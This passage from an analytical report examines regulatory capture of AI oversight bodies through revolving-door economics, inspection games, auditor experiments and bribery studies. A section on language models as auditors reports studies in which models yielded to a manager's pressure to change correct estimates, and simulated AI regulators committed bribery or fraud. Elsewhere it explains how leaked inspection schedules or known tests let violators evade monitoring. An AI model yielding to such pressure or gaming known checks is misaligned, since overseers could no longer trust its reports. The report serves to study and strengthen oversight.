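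The company then hires the experts who kept quiet. Their successors notice the hiring, whereas they wouldn't see a secret bribe. Nobody has to make or even hint at an offer, so there may be no incriminating message for investigators to find. The arrangement works only if the company deals with the agency often and cares about its future decisions, because otherwise it has no reason to reward someone who has already done it a favour. Developers that submit new models every few months would meet the first condition.

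Officials who want industry jobs may instead be stricter. Che gives two reasons in *"Revolving Doors" and Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995). An official who studies hard to become employable also becomes a better regulator. And if companies can't observe skill directly, an official can display it by finding problems that others miss. For example, an evaluator who discovers a serious flaw in a developer's safeguards shows potential employers that they are skilled.

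A related idea, explained in Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014), is that officials favour complicated rules because companies will pay for people who understand them. Such rules can be strict without benefiting the public. Brezis calls this knowledge, along with officials' connections, "bureaucratic capital" and argues that the revolving door leads officials to build up too much of it.

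Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, also defends the practice, but for a different reason. A utility that builds a power station has to trust that regulators won't later hold prices too low for it to recover what it spent. If a regulator may one day work for the utility, both sides have a reason to keep cooperating, and the utility invests more. An AI developer might likewise share early safety results more willingly with an enforcement body it trusted not to punish it for them. Some decisions that look lenient could therefore be good for the public, although the same trust would also help a company that wanted the body to bury a finding.

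Comparing how one official treats different companies is a better way to tell the two predictions apart than comparing officials who leave for industry with those who stay. The second comparison isn't enough because skilled people may both write better reports and receive more job offers, whatever their motives. If the hope of a job makes officials lenient, an evaluator who later joins company A should have been easier on A than colleagues were, but no easier on companies B and C. If evaluators are showing off their skill, they should have been at least as hard on A as on the others.

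Another test is to look at what happens when job prospects change. When an industry stops hiring, officials who had been lenient in the hope of a job should become stricter, while those who had been working hard to impress employers should ease off. In both tests, researchers need to measure whether officials' findings were correct as well as how harsh they were, because officials can appear rigorous by writing complicated rules or exaggerating dangers.

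Both predictions may also hold in the same agency. A developer gains from lenient evaluators, whereas a law firm or consultancy that helps developers comply gains from demanding ones, so which prediction holds depends largely on who is hiring. De Chiara and Schwarz cite studies of other regulators that support each prediction.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture far too readily. They require an account of the public interest that is open to disproof, evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and evidence of deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused much of the shift.

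A case that Kwak describes shows how demanding these requirements are. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that California's limits didn't apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. The case falls short on the first requirement, even though it looks like capture, because one can argue that freeing banks from fifty different sets of state rules makes credit cheaper for everyone. It probably also falls short on the third, because the regulator may have reached its view simply by reading the statute.

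Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board perhaps the closest American example of capture, but even it doesn't clearly meet the test for capture. They find its critics' evidence of harm to the public stronger than the evidence that the airlines' actions caused that harm.

The first requirement may be the hardest to meet for an AI body. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is by what the law says. In the EU, critics can compare decisions with the text of the AI Act, but the American testing centre has only voluntary agreements and an unpublished framework. If the centre dropped a biology test after meeting with a developer, critics would struggle to show that it had departed from its purpose. They would also need evidence that the developer had pushed for the change and that the test wasn't just a bad one.

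Some people object that "capture" is just a name for decisions the speaker dislikes, and much of the term's history supports them. After the 2008 financial crisis, commentators on the left and right blamed capture, often without solid evidence. The economist Roger Noll warned that any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone looking for capture can find a beneficiary to accuse. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls capture a "rather undisciplined political idea".

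The objection is a good reason to distrust casual accusations, but it doesn't show that capture is rare or imaginary. Regulators can be cleared of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, so the word is more than a term of abuse when the test is applied. If anything, the test clears too many regulators, as Carpenter and Moss acknowledge. It will often miss cultural capture because it requires intent, and an industry may win over its regulators without setting out to do so.

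They also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new agency. If industry influence cuts the public value of testing from $1 billion a year to $600 million, the capture is weak, and abolishing the tests would lose the public that $600 million a year. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulators are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

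An accusation against a particular AI body should meet all three requirements. A government needs much less to justify hiring independent experts or limiting job moves. It only has to judge that the danger is plausible and that the precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it can do so without suspecting any particular official.

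## How a leak weakens monitoring: inspection games

A company may want advance knowledge of where, when and how an enforcement body will look, as well as a lenient verdict. Game theorists can estimate what that knowledge is worth. In an inspection game, an inspector who can't check everything faces a party that may cheat, and each plans around what the other is likely to do. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to arms-control research in the 1960s.

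*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport as an example. A passenger who cares only about money buys a ticket if the chance of a check times the fine is more than the fare. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, checking one passenger in 20 is just enough. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost, although in the model the two should be equal. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. If half of them can do this, the average cost of travelling without a ticket falls from €3 to €1.50, which makes it cheaper than buying one.

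### What a leaked target list does to deterrence

Suppose an enforcement body visits 10 of 100 data centres each round, chosen at random, and one of the 100 is hiding a violation that any visit would uncover. The chance of detection is 10% a round, so the violator has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of escaping five rounds. If someone leaks the target list before each round, and the violator can move the evidence to a site that isn't on it, the violator escapes every time, while the body still makes and pays for all 50 visits.

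To deter a company from cheating, the probability of detection, p, times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $10 million and p is 0.1, the penalty must be more than $100 million. If the company has the inspection list with probability q, the probability of detection falls to p(1 − q).

| Chance of a leak (q) | Detection per round | Penalty needed to deter | Visits needed to restore 10% detection |
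| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | $100 million | 10 |
| 0.25 | 7.5% | $133 million | 14 |
| 0.5 | 5% | $200 million | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1% | $1 billion | 100 |

These figures assume that the company must decide whether to cheat before it knows whether it will get the list. A company that can start and stop at will, for example by running a forbidden training job for a week, can wait until it has the list. Its chance of detection is then zero, so no penalty will deter it.

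The body needs to hide which sites it has drawn, but it can reveal the odds of a visit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a few visits to spread over a longer series of periods. Each side randomises, because the other could exploit a fixed pattern. If the inspector publicly commits to the odds, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as any visits remain, and the inspector does better than without the commitment. But the inspected party in this model can count the visits, and it is free to cheat once they run out. So it may also be worth hiding how many visits are left in the year's budget.

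### Plans that allow for leaks

Another of Avenhaus's examples shows that a secret plan can do more harm when it leaks than a public one would. An inspector visits once during the year, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year catches any remaining violation. A violator profits until caught. If the company can see the visit, it can start cheating as soon as the inspector leaves. The inspector's best choice is then to visit in the middle of the year, which limits the violator to six months' profit even if everyone knows the date.

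If the company can't see the check, as might be the case with a remote one, the inspector can do better by choosing the date at random. Assuming the check never misses a violation or raises a false alarm, the violator can expect only about 37% of a year's profit. But if the date leaks, the violator can cheat during the longer of the periods before and after the visit, and will collect about 67% on average. A body that doubts it can keep the date secret would do better to announce a mid-year visit.

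*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015), which mentions insiders as one source of leaks, considers a defender with enough guards for two of four targets. Without a leak, the defender's best plan has an average score of 0. Suppose the attacker learns only whether target 1 has a guard. If the guards always cover the same pairs of targets, the attacker can then work out which targets are guarded, and the score drops to −4/3. The best plan against this leak scores −1/3 by guarding target 1 every time, so that the attacker learns nothing from the leak. An AI enforcement body that suspected a leak about visits to one site could likewise visit that site in every round. It would need to know which site the leak was likely to concern, and it would have fewer visits left for other sites.

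Air monitoring in the United States offers evidence of what happens when people know an inspection schedule. Many monitors ran only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare days when these monitors were on with days when they were off. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and more than 7% lower where a county had recently come close to the legal limit. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired. On monitored days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

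These gaps are far smaller than in the data-centre example, where the violator escapes detection entirely. An air monitor measures pollution from many factories and drivers, so no single polluter controls the reading. A company hiding one violation at its own site could exploit a leaked date much more fully.

### What a clean report is worth

A leak also makes clean reports less informative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies are breaking a rule, and inspections catch 80% of violators without accusing any innocent company. The inspectors catch 160 companies and issue 840 clean reports, of which 40 are wrong. A clean report lowers the probability that a company is breaking the rule from 20% to 4.8%.

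Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a leak has made a given violator impossible to detect. On average, the inspectors catch only 80 violators, and 120 of the 920 clean reports are wrong. A clean report then lowers the probability that a company is a violator only to 13%. Honest companies lose as well, because their clean reports are less convincing.

If the leak also weakens deterrence, the number of violators will grow. With 400 violators and the same even chance of a leak, the inspectors catch 160 and issue 840 clean reports, exactly as they did before the leak. But 240 of those clean reports (29%) are now wrong, up from 40. Because its totals haven't changed, the body would need an independent check to discover the problem, such as a second set of tests that the first team knew nothing about.

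The EPA's inspector general made this kind of check by comparing the agency's monitors with other measurements of pollution. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites where the monitor ran one day in three. Of the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18% met the legal standard but would have failed it if those days had been counted. The report found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site, but the EPA agreed to restrict access to the monitoring schedule.

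When people discover a leak years after it began, they have to reconsider every clean report issued since, as they did after staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained their regulator's confidential inspection lists.

### Which leaks do the most lasting damage

Nobody seems to have measured how long the damage from different kinds of leak lasts, so the comparison below is a rough judgment. It assumes that the body has discovered the leak and that the source has gone, because an insider who passes on every new target list can do damage for as long as they keep their job.

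| What leaks | How long the damage lasts | What it takes to replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule or target list | Until the next random draw | A new draw, at almost no cost |
| Selection criteria | Until the body changes them, perhaps years | Research into other signs of a violation |
| Detection method | As long as the body relies on it, possibly decades | A new method, which may not exist yet |
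| Informant's identity | Permanently, for that informant | Another person with the same access, if there is one |

A body can also make its schedule useless to a violator by checking all the time. Zou cites EPA figures from 1993 in which an air monitor cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day. AI inspections that need scarce experts would probably cost far more to expand.

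Selection criteria are the signs, such as unusual electricity use, that a body uses to choose which sites to visit. Good criteria might raise the chance of visiting a guilty site from 10% to 30%. If the criteria leaked, that chance could fall below 10%, possibly to zero, because a violator could learn to look ordinary. If the body chose five of the ten sites it visits completely at random, the chance of detection would stay at 5% or more, as long as the target list stayed secret.

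Keeping inspection methods secret may not always help the inspector. *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) models an inspector who sends scanners, dogs and officers of varying quality to places where a smuggler may have hidden goods. In this model, the inspector gains nothing by concealing how good each of these is at detection, as long as the choice of places stays random. But the smuggler can only choose where to hide the goods, and can't repackage them to defeat a particular scanner. An AI developer may be able to train a model to pass a known test, so the result supports publishing a test's accuracy more than publishing the test itself.

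A government that accuses another of cheating may also have to reveal how it knows, and the accused can then block that source of information. Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that commercial satellite pictures can help, because a government can show them in public without exposing its own satellites.

Losing an informant can be worse, because informants sometimes know things that inspectors have missed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that parts of Iraq's nuclear and biological weapons programmes came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Exposing one informant may also frighten off others the body has never met.

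### Secrets that inspectors carry away

Information can also leak in the opposite direction, when inspectors learn things about the inspected party that are unrelated to the rules they are checking. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and a rival wants proof that it hasn't. A deal must give the rival enough access to make secret arming too risky, without revealing so many weaknesses that the rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If, for example, the rival needs to see 12 buildings and the other state can safely open only eight, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

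Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three historical periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain's navy feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides signed a treaty after designing narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. In the 1990s Iraq resisted inspections of Saddam's palaces, partly because what inspectors learned there could have helped someone overthrow or kill him. The CIA did reportedly infiltrate the inspection teams.

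The records show that officials worried about exposure, but it is harder to prove that this worry decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman say that the 2003 Iraq war would have been avoided without this worry, which assumes that the United States would have accepted a clean inspection result. How much proof is enough is partly a political question. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, that the United States asked for seven, and that neither number came from a technical calculation.

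Better technology doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Vaynman argues that it helps when a state can use it from outside the other's borders, as with satellites, because the other state gives up nothing extra by signing a deal. Inside the borders, its value depends on whether the inspected state can verify what the inspectors are collecting. That state can fix a camera to point at one door, but it can't stop a human inspector from looking around. Vaynman expected AI to make agreements less likely overall, because it can piece together secrets from details that seem harmless, and an inspected state can't easily tell which details to hide. This was only a forecast, but AI has become much better at analysing large amounts of data since 2021.

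Daley applies the argument to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs and let monitors check them. Records of chip use could show whether a run had stayed below the limit. They could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where it is short of equipment and which sites do national-security work. If a state shares less because it fears spying, its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the fear worse. Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side confirm what the monitors have kept. He says nobody yet knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

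A neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether each side was complying. Coe and Vaynman say this would work only if both sides trusted the inspectorate to report honestly and to keep their rivals out. An inspectorate known to have corrupt staff would therefore make some agreements impossible, even if they had never leaked anything.

Companies face a similar choice when testing is voluntary, as it is at the American testing centre. If a favourable test is worth $100 million to a developer and a leak of its secrets would cost it $2 billion, the developer gains from taking part only if the chance of a leak is below 5%.

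Measures that protect an enforcement body's secrets can make it harder for a developer to protect its own. The European Commission can require a developer to switch off its logs during a test, which also prevents the developer from checking what the testers copied. A third party could hold sealed logs and open them only in a dispute, although its staff would then have access to both sides' secrets.

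## Experiments on auditors, bribes and rotation

Economists have tested some of these ideas by changing the rules for working auditors and by paying volunteers to play bribery games. Unlike a theoretical model, an experiment can show that a safeguard changes behaviour, though only among the people who took part and at the stakes they faced.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The most useful field evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 a court there ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report the readings to the state regulator.

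Under the scheme's rules, an auditor who filed a false report could lose their certification, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements, and the regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use.

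Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system. From all 473 plants eligible for audits in two industrial regions, they randomly chose 233 to come under new rules in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

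The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, while the repeat checks found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

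In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

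The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably have failed alone. For example, if a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

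The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses mattered, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent repeat check. Duflo and colleagues expect that without checks, auditors would simply have pocketed the higher fee. The honest-wage condition implies the same, since a wage premium can't deter an inspector who has no chance of being caught.

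### Why extra inspections did less

Over roughly the same period, the researchers worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). An earlier version of the paper reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations, but no more likely to find plants polluting at five times the limit.

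The regulator was already choosing its targets carefully. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The experiment's extra inspections therefore went mostly to plants with smaller violations, which the regulator seldom punished severely. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

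This weakens the earlier case for choosing some sites at random in case the selection criteria leak. Suppose a targeted visit is worth three units of benefit and a random visit one. Ten targeted visits are worth 30, while five of each are worth 20. If the criteria leak and targeted visits become worthless, the even split is still worth 5 and the fully targeted plan is worth nothing. On these figures, the split does better on average only if the chance of a leak is above two in three. However, random visits have another advantage not counted here, because a corrupt official can't sell a company an exemption from them.

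### Rotating officials in the laboratory

In 1998 the German government ordered its departments to rotate staff regularly in posts prone to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea on volunteers, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. A journal published the experiment in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

One player acts as a firm and another as an official. The firm may offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency, and pays a two-taler fee to make an offer. If the official accepts, the official receives three times the amount offered. The official then makes either an honest decision or a manipulated one that helps the firm, costs the official six talers and takes three talers from each of the 16 other people in the room. The table shows what the players earn in a round if the firm offers six talers and the official accepts,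 excluding losses caused by other pairs.

| Outcome | Firm | Official | Each other player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Bribe, manipulated decision | 48 | 48 | −3 |

An official who cares only about money would take the bribe and still decide honestly, and a firm that expected this would offer nothing. Bribery therefore depends on trust or on the hope of more bribes later. Each accepted bribe also carries a 0.3% chance that both players lose everything they have earned, which adds up to nearly 9% for a pair that exchanges a bribe in all 30 rounds.

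In an earlier experiment with the same game, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner found that harm to other players had almost no effect on bribery, but adding the 0.3% risk reduced it significantly.

Abbink ran new sessions in which 54 people met a random partner each round, and compared them with 36 people from the earlier experiment who had kept the same partner throughout. With rotation, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of manipulated decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials in the rotating group were about as likely to accept an offer, but less likely to do anything in return.

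In later experiments, rotation reduced corruption among officials, but its effect on firms varied. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when rotation paired them with strangers, and that German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating a bribe. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

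Rotation is much slower outside the laboratory. Customs services, for example, move officials between offices at regular intervals, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. A trader may deal with the same official many times before the next move, so the laboratory results probably overstate what rotation would achieve.

### From students to officials

Abbink's experiment may be weak evidence of how real officials behave, because its stakes were much lower. Players earned an average of about €18 for 90 minutes and could lose only their earnings. An official who takes a bribe risks prison and the loss of a career, and the bribe may be worth many years' pay.

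Armantier and Boly (2013), in *Comparing Corruption in the Laboratory and in the Field in Burkina Faso*, ran the same experiment first in a Canadian laboratory, then in a laboratory in Burkina Faso, and finally in an ordinary workplace setting there. In each, a candidate offered an exam grader a bribe for a better mark. Boly explains that participants in the workplace setting didn't know they were in an experiment. For several changes to the rules, the researchers found no statistically significant difference across the settings in the direction or size of the effect. *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?*, a working paper from the same project, reports that higher wages made graders less likely to accept a bribe both in the laboratory and outside it.

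A failure to find a difference may only mean that the samples were too small. But there is other evidence that behaviour in these games is informative about conduct outside them. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis, 2026) cites a study in Mozambique that found this by comparing how local leaders played a corruption game with independent evidence of whether they had misused real funds.

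Armantier and Boly (2012) reviewed earlier work in *On the External Validity of Laboratory Experiments on Corruption* and also found similar effects in more and less realistic experiments, but said the question of external validity remained open. The games are therefore better evidence about whether a safeguard helps than about how common bribery will be. The field comparisons also concern rules such as pay, not rotation, and involve far smaller sums than those at stake in AI.

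### Language models as auditors

Enforcement bodies may come to use language models for some inspection work, so it matters whether people can bribe or pressure the models. The closest experiment so far concerns company accounts. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models assist a fictional auditor. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. The client gave two reasons for the gap, each accounting for $550,000, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported setting aside $1.4 million.

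After a model gave its estimate, Wang sent it a message from Lee's boss, a colleague or the client's finance chief. The message called the estimate too high or too low without evidence. Some versions added an inducement for Lee, with the finance chief mentioning a job opening at the client or the boss mentioning a coming round of promotions. Others added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about an office move. Wang analysed only the trials in which the model's first estimate was correct.

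The models gave way less often with an inducement (52 of 1,484 trials, or 3.5%) than with an irrelevant sentence (194 of 1,484, or 13%). When the finance chief hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the finance chief added the irrelevant sentence. When the hint was of a promotion, OpenAI's three GPT-6 models referred it upward in 72% of trials, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

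Pressure from the boss worked better on some models than any inducement. When offered no inducement, two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, lowered their correct estimates at the boss's request in 38 of 38 and 43 of 48 trials, respectively. For an enforcement body using models like these, a captured manager could be more dangerous than a company offering jobs.

The inducements were mild hints in a single message, and the benefit went to Lee, not the model. Accountants also have explicit rules about job offers from clients, and the models behaved most alike where rules were explicit. AI evaluators have far fewer settled rules for a model to follow. Wang also didn't test whether an insider could remove the resistance by rewriting the model's instructions.

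In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had models play the institutions of three simulated governments, including regulators, without planting any bribes. They used another model to look for corruption in the transcripts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found acts such as bribery, fraud or favouritism in none of ten runs under one form of government and in six of ten under another. Qwen3.5-4B committed such acts in every run. They conclude that, except for models that fail everywhere, the structure of the government matters more than the choice of model.

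The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Each combination of model and government had only 8 to 12 runs. The governments also ranged from 21 to 28 institutions, so some offered more opportunities for corruption than others. When people checked a sample of the transcripts, they disagreed with the judging model on 18% of the passages it had marked as corrupt, and a single serious enough passage caused a whole run to be counted as corrupt.

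### What carries over to AI evaluation

The main idea of the Gujarat reform doesn't require many auditors. If only three organisations were qualified to evaluate five AI developers, a developer could cultivate all three in advance, but random assignment would still prevent it from dismissing an evaluator for a harsh report or hiring one for a lenient record. A central fund would also end direct payment by the developer, a practice EU rules allow for notified bodies.

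Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when the auditors need a long time to learn a client's affairs, as evaluators of AI developers probably would. They add that auditors in a market with few competitors may guard their reputations more carefully, but that recent American experience shows concern for reputation isn't enough without a regulator watching.

Repeat checks would be harder to apply to AI audits. A second team that ran the same prompts on the same AI model would expose invented results, but if the first team's test was half-hearted, the second team would get the same low score. To find out whether the first team had tried hard enough, the second would have to design its own tests, which takes scarce experts. Bonuses for matching the second team's results could also encourage the two teams to agree instead of looking harder.

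Random checks are less reliable when there are few reports. If a body received ten reports a year, three of them false, and rechecked two at random, it would miss all three almost half the time. But ten reports may be few enough to recheck every one. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the checkers might start colluding with the auditors, which seems more likely in a field where most experts know one another.

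Rotation would work less well with so few AI companies than it did in Abbink's experiment. Abbink drew each player's partners from a group of only three but didn't tell the players, hoping they would imagine a larger group. AI developers would know how many evaluators there were. If evaluators moved among five companies once a year, a developer could expect to meet the same person again and might promise to remember a favour. Evaluators would also need time after each move to learn a new company's systems, which Abbink's game left out. And an evaluator who had worked on all five companies' models would know secrets about each that the other four would like to have. A body might do better to leave its technical staff in place and rotate only the person who signs the report.

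More accurate reports may also change little unless someone acts on them. The Gujarat plants that cut their pollution were those likely to face a severe penalty if reported honestly. CAISSI can't penalise anyone, so it could adopt every part of the reform and learn more about dangerous models without making developers fix them.

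## Statistics on revolving doors and bribed inspections

Economists can't randomly assign officials the prospect of an industry job, so they compare decisions that officials have already made, usually based on who later left and where they went. This comparison depends on the assumption that the officials, or the cases they handled, were otherwise alike.

The simplest statistic is how many officials move to industry. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, followed 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 26 left the agency and 15 of those later worked or consulted for drug companies. *FDA and the Public Interest* (Mezher, 2016) reports that Bien and Prasad thought such moves seemed logical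 but questioned whether reviewers always act in the public interest. They found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*. Their count shows that the opportunity for it is common, but only records of individual decisions could show whether the 15 had judged drugs differently from their colleagues.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, used US Patent and Trademark Office records to link just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them. They then looked for the examiners on lists of licensed patent practitioners, who file applications for inventors. Nearly all the examiners who became practitioners joined law firms, and many had earlier judged applications from firms they might want to work for.

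The office allocates applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so an examiner can't pick out a favoured firm's easiest cases. After adjusting for each examiner's generosity and each firm's overall success, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners' grant rates were 8.5 percentage points higher for the firm that later hired them. The average grant rate was 63%, so about 71 of every 100 applications from that firm would succeed instead of 63.

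Examiners also granted broader patents to clients of the law firms that later hired them. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their claims by adding qualifying words, on average about 65 to the shortest independent claim. These clients added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer. Later patents also cited their patents 21–27% less often than others, which suggests lower quality.

Three findings count against the innocent explanation that an examiner comes to admire one firm's work, grants more of its applications, and then applies for a job there. The resulting patents received fewer citations, whereas better applications should have led to more. Examiners also granted about 5 percentage points more applications from other law firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, although those firms never hired them. Finally, examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities,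 where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at whether leniency varied with the job market. In years of strong private-sector job growth, examiners favoured their future employers by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 7.4 in weak years. One would expect this if the hope of a job made them lenient. The 7.4-point gap in weak years may mean that examiners were planning ahead, or that some honestly preferred a particular firm's work. The study's weakest assumption is that such preferences explain little of the result.

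None of this requires a secret deal. As Tabakovic and Wollmann put it, an examiner may just avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for an important favour.

### Lawyers at the SEC

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, found almost the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Their study, which a journal published in 2015, covers 336 trial lawyers and 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection, 103 of the lawyers had moved to private law firms, 37 had left for other employers and 196 were still at the SEC.

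The parties settle 93% of these cases, and a settlement can be harsh or lenient, so deHaan and colleagues measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms obtained larger amounts. They did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures.

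The lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC were tougher on all three measures. Compared with joining a firm that does a middling amount of this work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

DeHaan and colleagues checked whether talent explained this by adjusting for law school, experience and the likelihood of leaving, and the results held. If talent explained everything, they would have expected the best lawyers who left for other kinds of firm to have been tough too, but they found no sign of that.

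However, on some measures, SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms enforced the rules less aggressively if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. These firms may have wanted them for their connections.

The study's main weakness is that its data begin when the SEC files charges. A lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation of one company and then prosecuted five others harshly would look tough. deHaan and colleagues tried to check for this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would find hard to drop. Lawyers who wanted to do favours should have brought milder charges in those cases, but there was no evidence that they did. This result is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence that lawyers weren't dropping other cases as favours.

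In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had joined the SEC from private law firms, and found no systematic difference between their cases and those of other SEC lawyers. This is somewhat reassuring for AI bodies that recruit from developers, although the lawyers had come from firms that usually defended companies, not from the companies themselves.

### Why patents and securities cases gave different answers

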